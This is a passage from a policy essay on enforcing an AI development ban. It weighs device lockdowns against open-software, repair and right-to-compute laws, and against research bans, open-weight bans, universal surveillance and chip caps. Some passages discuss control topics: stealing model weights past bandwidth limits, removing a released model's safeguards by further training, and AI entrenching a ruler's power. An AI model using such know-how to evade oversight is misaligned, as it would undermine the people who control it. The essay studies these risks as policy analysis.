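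North Korea no longer has only one phone supplier. 38 North's *The Big Expansion of North Korea’s Cellular Sector* (2026) counts 24 smartphone brands, up from a handful in the early years. Many phones are rebranded Chinese models, according to Arab News' *Pyongyang calling*, although United Nations sanctions prohibit their import. The state keeps control because every legal phone must pass inspection and carry the state's software. A large country could also let many companies sell phones if it required all of them to install the same controls.

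Phone makers elsewhere already have many of the systems needed to control which software runs on a device. Apple reviewed 9.1 million app submissions in 2025 and rejected 2.1 million, according to its transparency report. If each review took an hour, the work would require about 4,500 full-time reviewers, which a large government could easily afford. But these were finished apps for one company's devices. A state that also locked PCs would have to deal with the scripts, spreadsheets and private programs that businesses write every day.

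North Korea's isolation would be harder to copy. Most North Koreans can reach only a national intranet, so they cannot download tools that break the locks. A large economy that cut itself off this way would lose trade, foreign software and contact with researchers abroad. North Korea avoids some of this loss by adapting Android and Chinese hardware. If every country locked its devices, no country could borrow technology from a more open one.

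However, a country can lock down its devices and still use digital technology. 38 North's *More Than Smartphones* (2026) describes electronic wallets as widely popular in Pyongyang. These wallets may even strengthen the state's control, since people who depend on an approved phone for payments have more to lose by altering it.

The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) attributes North Korea's success to the government's technical lead over its citizens. China has millions of programmers, many of whom could look for flaws in a lock or teach others to remove it. The Chinese government could give programmers unlocked machines under supervision, as Soviet institutes did with their computers, but programmers are also the people most able to develop AI in secret.

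## Free software, repair rights and laws that keep devices open

In much of the world, a government that wanted to lock people's computers would face licences and laws that keep devices open. Free software licences, repair laws, sideloading mandates and "right to compute" laws each protect a different freedom. Most of them restrain companies, so they would do less to stop a government.

### Free software and GPLv3

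Free software gives its users the right to run, study, change and share a program. To change it, they need the source code, the readable text that programmers write. The GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known free software licence, requires anyone who distributes a covered program to supply the source code and pass on the same rights.

TiVo found a gap in version 2 of the licence. Its video recorders ran Linux, and the company published the source code as required. But the recorders checked the software's digital signature and would not start a modified version, so owners could change the code but not run their version on their own machines.

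The Free Software Foundation closed this gap in version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPLv3), released in June 2007. A company that sells a household product containing GPLv3 software must also supply any keys or instructions that the owner needs to install a changed version. The rule doesn't apply if nobody, including the manufacturer, can change the software on the product. Network operators may refuse access to a modified device if the change harms the network or breaks its communication rules.

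GPLv3 covers only programs whose authors choose it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, objected to the rule on keys and kept the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, under version 2, so phone makers can build locked Android phones on Linux. Other companies avoid GPLv3 programs. Apple kept shipping an old version of Bash, a program for typing commands, after newer versions moved to GPLv3, and in 2019 it made a different program the default on Macs.

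### Repair laws and section 1201

Repair laws give owners and independent shops access to parts, tools and manuals. They help people restore a device to working order but generally don't let them replace its operating system. Bode (2026) reports in *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* that eight US states have passed such laws and that legislators in 22 states introduced more than 50 further bills in 2026.

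Oregon and Colorado also restrict parts pairing, in which a device checks each part and won't work fully with one its manufacturer hasn't approved. An authority could use the same technique to stop people from adding memory or a faster graphics card. But the repair laws in Minnesota, California and Oregon exempt game consoles, which combine powerful graphics chips with some of the tightest locks on the market.

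The EU adopted its repair directive in 2024, and member states had to apply it from 31 July 2026. Manufacturers must repair certain products at a reasonable price even after the legal guarantee ends. They may not use software or hardware to obstruct repairs unless they have a legitimate reason, such as protecting intellectual property. The original list of products included phones, tablets and servers but not laptops.

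In the United States, breaking a software lock to repair a device may violate copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including the software inside a phone or tractor. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses. The exemptions adopted in October 2024 let owners repair many consumer devices and remove restrictions on what software their phones, tablets, smart televisions and routers can run, which is known as jailbreaking. For game consoles, the exemptions cover only repairs to the disc drive.

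The exemptions permit people to break a lock, but not to sell or distribute tools for breaking it. Skilled owners therefore benefit much more than those who would need to buy a ready-made tool.

### The Digital Markets Act and Japan's smartphone act

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large technology companies that the European Commission designates. Article 6(4) requires them to let people install apps and app stores from outside the official store, and to make sure these work properly. Gatekeepers may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the device or its operating system, according to the text in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*.

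Apple opened the iPhone to other app stores in the EU in March 2024, but charged developers who accepted its new terms €0.50 for each user's first installation in a year, after the first million. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million for breaking a separate rule, which protects developers who direct customers to offers outside the App Store, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026). That October, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argued in its *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025) that Apple was also breaching article 6(4). In July 2026, Apple lost a court challenge to its gatekeeper status for the iPhone's operating system and the App Store, according to iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026).

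Apple (2026) then replaced the installation fee with a 5 per cent commission on digital sales in apps from outside its store, starting on 1 October. It also let more organizations, including nonprofits and government bodies, run a store or offer apps from a website. But every app must still pass Notarization, a basic review by Apple. *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an online commenter who complains that Apple "retains ultimate control over app developers' dealings with users". A government that wanted to keep AI apps off iPhones could therefore still do much of that through Apple alone.

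Rival app stores account for "well under 1%" of iPhone app distribution, according to Baksheev, who runs one of them, in *Apple's new iOS terms in the EU are live*. Another, Setapp Mobile, closed in February 2026, and its owner blamed Apple's complex and changing terms.

Web browsers could offer another way to run software that Apple has not reviewed. But Apple long required every iPhone browser to use Apple's engine, the part that interprets web pages and runs their scripts. It now permits other engines in the EU. Shivam reports in *Why Mozilla wants EU to challenge Apple's iPhone browser restrictions* that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, objects that it would have to publish a second app and ask users to move their bookmarks and passwords themselves. According to Clubic's *Navigateurs sur iPhone*, the European Commission said in late November 2026 that it was discussing the matter with Apple,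 but it had opened no formal proceedings.

Android already allowed sideloading, so article 6(4) required much less of Google. The Commission provisionally found in March 2025 that Google's app store broke the rule on directing customers to other offers. Google's identity checks for Android developers are due to expand beyond the first four countries in 2027. They may raise a new question under article 6(4), because Google would have to show that they were strictly necessary.

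Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act, which took full effect on 18 December 2025, also requires Apple and Google to allow other app stores. It gives iPhone owners less freedom than the EU law, since Apple lets users install apps directly from developers' websites only in the EU. Brazil opened the iPhone to other stores in June 2026, according to Baksheev.

### Montana's right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) was the first US law of its kind. It requires any state or local government restriction on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest. The act defines such an interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. Computing resources include hardware, software, algorithms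 and encryption.

The act gives four examples of a compelling interest:

- requiring a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances from data centres

This list is not exhaustive. An earlier draft in the Montana Legislature limited the accepted interests to "public health or safety", but lawmakers removed those words. *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, from the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, still describes the law as if it contained them.

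A safety coalition could probably show without much trouble that preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, but it would be harder to show that a ban had to cover home computers. To restrict gaming cards, Montana would have to prove under its own test that a narrower measure, such as controls on data centres, was not enough. The lockdown argument assumes this in its fourth premise.

The words "lawful purposes" could weaken the protection, because Montana could make unauthorized AI training a crime and then argue that the act no longer protected such training. Opponents would reply that the new criminal law was itself a restriction that had to pass the test. No court appears to have settled this.

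Other states have moved more slowly. New Hampshire's House passed a similar bill in March 2026 after a committee supported it 15 to 0, but the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026). The Ohio Legislative Service Commission explains that Ohio's bill would protect developing and possessing computing resources as well as using them. The bill left committee in June, but the full House had not passed it by August.

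Much of the organized support for a right to compute comes from groups that oppose AI regulation more generally. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for state lawmakers, included a right to compute among its model laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). NetChoice, an internet industry group, testified for the New Hampshire bill in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). These groups bring money and lobbying experience, but they may care mainly about cloud services and data centres. They might accept a compromise that spared those businesses and restricted home computers.

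### Rules that encourage locks

Some government rules also give manufacturers reasons to lock devices. In 2015, US regulators wanted to stop owners from reprogramming Wi-Fi routers to transmit outside permitted limits. The manufacturer TP-Link responded by blocking all outside software on some models, although the regulators were concerned only with the radio settings. In a 2016 settlement, TP-Link paid $200,000 over routers that could exceed the power limits and agreed to look for ways to let owners install open-source software again.

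The EU's Radio Equipment Directive gives the Commission a broader power. The Commission can select types of equipment whose manufacturers must ensure that a device loads only software that complies with the rules when combined with the radio. Manufacturers could meet this requirement by protecting only the radio, but locking the whole device may be cheaper.

Age checks could create similar pressure. A 2025 California law requires operating systems to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range to apps. In August 2026, the state Assembly voted 69 to 0 to give its final approval to a further bill on age signals, according to LegiScan's *California AB1856* (2026). The 2025 law relies on the age someone enters, so it doesn't require a locked device. But anyone who can modify the operating system can make it send a false age. If lawmakers later demanded reliable signals, manufacturers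 might have to prevent such changes or use remote attestation to detect them.

### How a government could get around these protections

A government could weaken most of these protections without banning free software or repealing a whole law.

| Protection | Who must comply | How a government could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| GPLv3 | Companies that distribute covered programs | Order all devices locked, so that manufacturers had to stop using those programs |
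| Repair laws | Manufacturers | Exempt locks that enforce the AI ban |
| Section 1201 exemptions | Copyright owners, who cannot use section 1201 against exempted acts | Refuse to renew them, or outlaw the AI software |
| Digital Markets Act, article 6(4) | Designated gatekeepers | Grant an exemption for public security |
| Japan's smartphone act | Apple and Google | Add a new purpose to the list of exceptions |
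| Montana's right to compute | State and local government | Repeal it, or pass a federal ban |

Under GPLv3, a company that cannot obey both the licence and a government order must stop distributing the program. The licence therefore could not prevent a lockdown, but it would make one harder because manufacturers would have to replace useful software.

The jailbreaking exemption under section 1201 covers only changes that let a device run lawfully obtained programs or that remove unwanted ones. If a ban made an AI program illegal to obtain, the exemption would no longer cover jailbreaking a device to run it.

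The Digital Markets Act (European Union, 2022) lets the Commission exempt a gatekeeper from article 6(4) on grounds of public health or public security. The Commission can act on its own initiative, and provisionally in urgent cases, but must review the exemption at least once a year. An exemption would allow Apple or Google to close its devices but not require it, so the EU would need another law to make them do so. Japan's act has exceptions for security, privacy and the protection of minors, and the cabinet can add other purposes without parliament having to amend the act.

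Montana's act does not change federal law, and the right it creates limits only state and local government. A later legislature could also repeal the act by an ordinary vote. According to the Mackinac Center, some New Hampshire legislators want to put the right in their state constitution instead, where it would be much harder to remove.

These laws may obstruct a lockdown more through their lasting effects than through their legal force. Repealing a sideloading law would not lock the PCs people already own. Hobbyists who have installed their own operating systems could teach others, and repair shops would know how to keep old machines working. Businesses that depend on open computers would also have reason to resist. Linux runs on a large share of the world's servers, and many companies write private programs that no app store has reviewed. China postponed its Green Dam filtering mandate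 after users and foreign companies protested, though it had other means of censorship.

A ruler willing to accept these losses could still proceed. The same machines and skills would make a safety coalition's ban easier to evade.

### The case for more closed devices

Supporters of tighter control argue that openness exposes ordinary people to fraud. Apple points out that no store operator supervises apps offered directly from websites, so a criminal could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed. Google's malware figures also support the case for tighter control. *Cybersecurity at Risk*, a report by the think tank ECIPE, says the EU should not penalize companies for restricting software to counter imminent threats for which they have evidence.

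These are good reasons to lock devices by default and make the locks awkward to remove, but weaker reasons to forbid removal, because most owners want protection from fraud and will leave it on. Manufacturers can offer both the protection and a way to remove it, as they do with unlockable Android phones. Some people will still follow a fraudster's instructions to remove the protection, though a delay like Google's should help.

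A lock against unauthorized AI could not let the computer's owner override it, because the owner is the person it has to stop. If someone released the weights of a model capable of causing a catastrophe, as Peter Barnett fears, a legal right to modify one's computer could help people run the model even after the authority had closed every large data centre.

This objection is weak as long as dangerous models need far more hardware than a household owns. It would become much stronger if one gaming graphics card were enough, and a safety coalition might then ask legislatures to repeal the protections. In a democracy, the coalition would have to argue for repeal publicly, and opponents could propose narrower controls. A ruler who controlled the legislature and the courts could repeal the protections without that debate.

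## Ways to enforce a ban without locking every device

An authority has at least five options for dealing with forbidden AI besides controlling people's computers. It could ban the research that makes home computers capable enough for it, stop companies from publishing new models, watch people instead of machines, limit the supply of chips, or tolerate small systems and keep its own ahead of them. The fourth premise of the lockdown argument is that nothing milder than controlling computers would stop people from using them for forbidden AI.

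### Banning the research that lowers compute needs

Dangerous AI comes within reach of home computers mainly because researchers find better methods, so the draft treaty would stop much of that research. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary because better methods would keep improving AI even if compute were limited.

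The benefit could be large. If compute needs keep falling threefold a year, then in about 5 years one gaming card running for a year would be enough for a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today. If a ban slowed the fall to 1.3-fold a year, reaching that point would take about 22 years.

The treaty would restrict research into methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and into ways of training a model outside monitored data centres. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and how to manufacture them. An international office could extend these restrictions, for example to consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Nobody could fund, teach or publish research that the office had prohibited. Researchers could still build specialized systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

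Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce these rules because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. They added up the contributors to six leading models, getting 2,708, and then allowed for companies that don't publish contributor lists. The table gives their estimates for this group and for wider ones. The last column assumes officials interview everyone four times a year and spend one working day on each interview.

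| Group | Estimated size | Officials needed for interviews |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to developing leading models | Hundreds | Fewer than 20 |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | 80 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | About 1,100 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 16,000 |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 160,000 for every 10 million |

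Even monitoring everyone who attends AI conferences would take far fewer officials than searching home computers. A research ban could ignore the much larger number of people who only copy published methods, because they don't reduce the computing power needed to develop AI.

American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, whose own governments could observe. Officials would also track where researchers worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Inspectors would check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which could be a sign of secret research. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists from 1994. Paying 5,000 researchers $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year.

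A country that hosted a secret project could still obstruct the search. Inspectors would get access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratory. Peter Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

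Small projects would be even harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large efforts, but admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to run on a single consumer graphics card. A research ban is therefore least effective at preventing the discovery that would do most to make home computers dangerous.

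The ban would also limit free inquiry. Its closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produces it, even outside government. In 1979, the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates the right to free speech.

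An AI research ban would affect many more people than nuclear secrecy, because much of the knowledge is already in private hands and people use the same methods for harmless products. Scher and colleagues hope the ban would do little damage outside AI but concede that it might have to be "somewhat broad" within the field. In a footnote, they suggest that governments could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A ruler could use such a law against scientists he finds inconvenient. Still, a ban on some research would leave everyone else free to program, while a strict software whitelist would not.

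AI that can do research would undermine this approach. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to superintelligence. In 2026, Barnett listed the race to automate AI research among the trends that could soon make restraint impossible. He expects limits on human researchers to be far less effective once AI can do their work. A person with such a system would need fewer colleagues, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. The authority would then have to monitor how people used finished models, including any on home computers.

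### Stopping new open-weight models

Plan A would let companies keep training AI but stop them from producing new open-weight models after 2030. Scott Alexander explains in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that nobody would search computers for existing open-weight models. The rule could work without searches because few companies can afford to train a leading model. He estimates that recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and doubts that companies would give away models that cost $10 billion.

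A company that keeps its model's weights private can refuse dangerous requests, ban users and correct mistakes, but it loses that control when it publishes the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, notes that nobody can recall a released model and that users can bypass its safeguards through further training.

A ban on open weights could leave a few companies in control of AI. Plan A therefore requires them to publish their algorithms, so that any company with enough compute could build a comparable model. Plan A predicts that in 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

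*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement from the AI Futures Project, describes a system in which companies would train models in secure data centres and publish nearly all their code and experiments. The weights and some of the training data would stay inside. Outgoing data would be limited to about one megabyte per second to make the weights harder to steal, and a public database would keep a copy of everything that left.

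At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days to copy if a thief could use the whole connection. Users would have to bid for a share of the connection, and anyone could examine the outgoing data, so a thief would probably have to hide the weights in other files and take much longer. The limit would be less useful against an insider who carried the weights out on a storage device.

The AI Futures Project estimates that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects if companies published their research, compared with 47 per cent if auditors released edited reports and 14 per cent if researchers could not leave the secure site. These are rough guesses, and the group acknowledges that its members are not security experts. It still prefers publication because outside experts could check companies' safety claims and because it fears bad regulation more than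 secret projects.

This is nearly the opposite of MIRI's approach. Published algorithms could help someone with a gaming card train a better model or improve an old open-weight one. Plan A is meant to limit that danger by slowing the discovery of new algorithms. Companies would have less reason to look for them if competitors could copy them immediately, and governments could forbid particular lines of research. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan's basic rule that governments see each other's AI research and then discuss whether to ban any of it.

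But a ban could come too late. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with AI that keeps learning after its release. Companies around the world notice quickly, and a frantic debate follows over whether to allow the research. By then, anyone could have copied the published results.

Models already in circulation are a bigger gap. If open models still trail those of leading companies by about four months when the rule begins in 2030, the public will already have models as capable as the companies' best from autumn 2029. People with copies could then improve them with further training, newly published methods or more computation per answer.

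Barnett explains that even an unpublished model is hard to withdraw, because developers save many versions during training and spread copies across many chips. No later rule could remove every copy, which is a strong reason to stop publication before anyone trains a dangerous model.

Alexander also warns that a government might adopt the ban on open weights but not the duty to publish algorithms. This would suit a ruler or a dominant company well, since citizens would then depend on AI services that the ruler or company controlled.

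### Watching people instead of machines

An authority could leave computers unlocked and watch the people who use them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version in 2019 as part of his "vulnerable world hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, technology may eventually make mass destruction so easy that civilization will not survive without much stronger policing and international government.

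Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million might be willing to cause such destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000. The police would therefore have to notice their preparations and intervene.

He imagines everyone wearing a neck tag fitted with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings as they arrived and send anything suspicious to an official, who could speak to the wearer or dispatch the police. People could remove the tag only where other sensors monitored them. The system would not need to break encryption, because the cameras could record what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

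Monitoring people as they use computers would cover machines that remote attestation misses, because someone with an old offline PC would still have to sit down in front of it. But starting a training run may take a single command, after which the computer can run unattended for months. The monitoring system would have to recognize that one command among everything else people type.

Bostrom calculated that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world economic output. For 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He thought falling prices for cameras, data storage and AI might soon make this affordable.

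Surveillance used to require a great many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of about 16 million, or roughly one for every 180 people. At that ratio, watching the whole world would take about 44 million employees, and they could listen to only a fraction of its conversations.

AI removes much of that limit. Suppose each person speaks and types a total of 20,000 words a day, and an AI model can check a million words for $1. Checking everything one person says and writes would then cost about $7 a year. If the price fell fivefold each year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, the yearly cost would be about 30 cents two years later. Analysing continuous video would cost much more.

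People would still have to investigate the alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 worldwide each day, officials would have 8 million false alarms to check. At 15 minutes each, this would take 250,000 officers working eight hours every day. AI could do some of the checking, but it might make mistakes similar to those of the system that raised the alarm.

Companies already monitor some conversations with their chatbots. Alexander recalls that OpenAI banned a user over troubling posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders decided against it, and the user later killed eight people in Canada. Software can find worrying conversations with little effort, but a person still has to judge whether the danger is real. Monitoring also misses anyone who runs a model at home.

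The main objection to universal monitoring is the power it gives the authority that runs it. Bostrom acknowledges that it could help a despotic government protect itself from rebellion, and he does not claim that its benefits outweigh such dangers. He suggests requiring the consent of several independent groups before anyone can use the system. Like shared control of chip licences, this would offer little protection if one ruler controlled every group.

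Governments could also build the system in advance and use it only in an emergency. This would save years if a threat appeared suddenly, but a later government could simply switch it on.

Universal monitoring therefore does little to refute the lockdown argument's fourth premise. A camera around everyone's neck would take away far more privacy than a locked laptop. Watching a small group, such as leading AI researchers or people who buy dozens of graphics cards, would be much milder, but it would work only while few people outside that group could build dangerous systems.

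### Cutting or freezing chip production

Limiting chip production would let an authority control a few factories instead of billions of devices. The draft treaty would let its Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing enough to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Such a cap could be a drastic change. If the world had 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 9 per cent failed each year, replacing those would take 5.4 million a year. At recent growth rates, manufacturers would have sold more than 40 million in 2026.

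Scher and colleagues also consider banning the production of all new AI chips if governments cannot prevent smuggling. They prefer monitored production because chips are useful for permitted AI services. Under a more drastic plan, governments would close chip factories and destroy existing chips. A country that abandoned the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others much more time to intervene.

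Production limits would require little surveillance of ordinary people. Scher and colleagues expect the limits to have little effect on other products, because inspectors can recognize current AI chips by their large high-speed memory and specialized circuits. But gaming cards use a different kind of memory, so a rule based on high-speed memory would miss them. To slow the spread of capable home computers, the authority would also have to limit gaming cards or require manufacturers to redesign them, as Plan A would if consumer hardware production grew too much.

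A freeze leaves existing chips in use. They would become more useful each year as methods improved, so a long freeze would also need limits on research. The freeze itself would slow research somewhat, because developers would have less compute for experiments.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, instead wants the world to be able to cut available compute temporarily, by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment, according to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button*. He argues that a year of emergency work could achieve as much as a hundred years of less urgent work. An authority could make such a cut by refusing to renew licences on chips that needed them, while stopping production could not reduce compute so quickly.

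If the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, a 90 per cent cut returns it to its level about two years earlier, and a 99 per cent cut almost four years earlier. That would slow companies racing each other. But 1 per cent of 60 million H100-equivalents is still 600,000, enough to repeat Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute in a little over three days if one project had them all. So the authority would also have to control how people used the remaining chips.

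A large cut would also make secret hardware more important. A hidden project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have less than 0.2 per cent as much computing power as the rest of the world before a 99 per cent cut, and about 17 per cent as much afterwards. It could then overtake every legal project.

The end of the pause would be dangerous too. If research continued and cut the compute needed threefold each year, developers would get their chips back after two years with methods nine times as efficient. Someone would also have to decide when the critical moment had arrived, and might act too late. A pause would be useful if people had a specific job to finish, such as repairing vulnerable software, but it would do little for a ruler who wants to permanently keep citizens from having capable AI.

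### Tolerating small systems and staying ahead

The authority could instead accept that home computers will become more capable and make sure that its own systems remain better. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this might work. Their model calculates performance from the amount of money spent on training:

performance = f(compute that the money buys)

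The function f represents how efficiently developers turn compute into performance. Over time, each dollar buys more compute and better methods get more performance from it. This has two effects:

- **Access effect:** a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training a system to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021.
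- **Performance effect:** the same amount of money buys better performance, so the biggest spenders can reach levels that nobody had reached before.

The table shows both effects for one gaming card running for a year and a company's training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each figure is the compute needed to match the result with today's methods. The figures assume that each run's amount of computation stays the same over time and that better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year.

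| When training takes place | One gaming card | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| In 5 years | 7 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| In 10 years | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

The company's lead over the home developer stays at about 33,000-fold, but after ten years the home developer can do what only the company can do today.

Pilz and colleagues think the real gap between leading companies and others may widen, because the leaders increase their spending faster and keep some of their methods private. They recommend concentrating on the largest developers, who will probably encounter dangerous abilities first. Governments could then prepare defences before those abilities spread.

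A ruler or company that only needs stronger AI than everyone else has a good reason not to restrict laptops. If its systems can find software flaws earlier, predict opponents' plans and produce better weapons, a citizen's weaker model may not threaten it. In direct competition, such as financial trading, even a small advantage can bring most of the rewards.

A government's lead in AI is not enough to keep people safe if models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability. Pilz and colleagues warn that some fields, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour the attacker. A government with the best AI in the world might still be unable to protect everyone from a disease engineered with the help of a weaker model.

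A lead can also become less valuable when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now buys almost no improvement. If the same happened to an ability that citizens could use against a ruler, citizens would eventually match the ruler in that ability. A ruler who feared any capable system outside the state's control would have to act before then.

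### Whether society can adapt

In a 2024 paper on societal adaptation, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that controlling who has AI will become harder as more developers can build advanced systems. They propose reducing the harm that a given level of access causes. Society can try to avoid harmful uses, defend against those that occur, and repair the damage afterwards. Governments could respond to hacking, for example, by prosecuting hackers, helping companies fix weak software, and making hospitals keep backups.

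The six-to-seven-month lag that Barry found on hacking gives defenders little time to adapt. They can use the best models during those months to find and fix flaws, but users also have to install the fixes. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed that defenders' better AI is not enough to protect users if the updates arrive late.

Scher and colleagues reply that society cannot rely on adaptation, because at least one new technology will almost certainly be catastrophic and too hard to defend against. Biological weapons are one possible example, and advanced nanotechnology is a more speculative one. The argument is strong for superintelligence, which might create many such technologies at once. It is weaker for the modest models a ruler might want to suppress, since societies already deal with fraud, propaganda and ordinary hacking.

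Adaptation could also make a ban easier to enforce. Better screening of DNA orders, for example, would prevent some uses of a dangerous model even if the authority could not find every copy. This would raise the level of AI ability that society could safely tolerate, so the authority could leave home computers unrestricted for longer.

### When superiority becomes permanent

An authority that allows home computers may still gain too much power. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AI as capable as humans could make a political system last for millions of years. Human rulers die, change their minds and depend on officials who may disobey. AI systems could preserve exact copies of a ruler's goals, check one another for changes and carry out orders indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a government could become this stable if it were also powerful enough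 to defeat any outside challenge.

Such a ruler might not need to lock anyone's laptop. The ruler could use better AI to watch for organized opposition, and a large lead in compute, robots and weapons to defeat it. Citizens would keep their general-purpose computers but have no realistic way to remove the government.

Over centuries, however, the ruler could not count on having the most capable systems. If performance reached a ceiling, citizens' systems might eventually match the ruler's. The ruler would then have to rely on having many more machines or restrict everyone else's, so a policy that left laptops unrestricted for decades could still end with them locked down.

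Plan A divides compute among companies and countries to prevent this concentration of power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan's aims include slowing AI development and spreading power more widely. But these aims can conflict. If ten companies can build systems near the permitted limit, no single ruler can easily dominate, but inspectors have to watch ten companies, any of which might break the rules.
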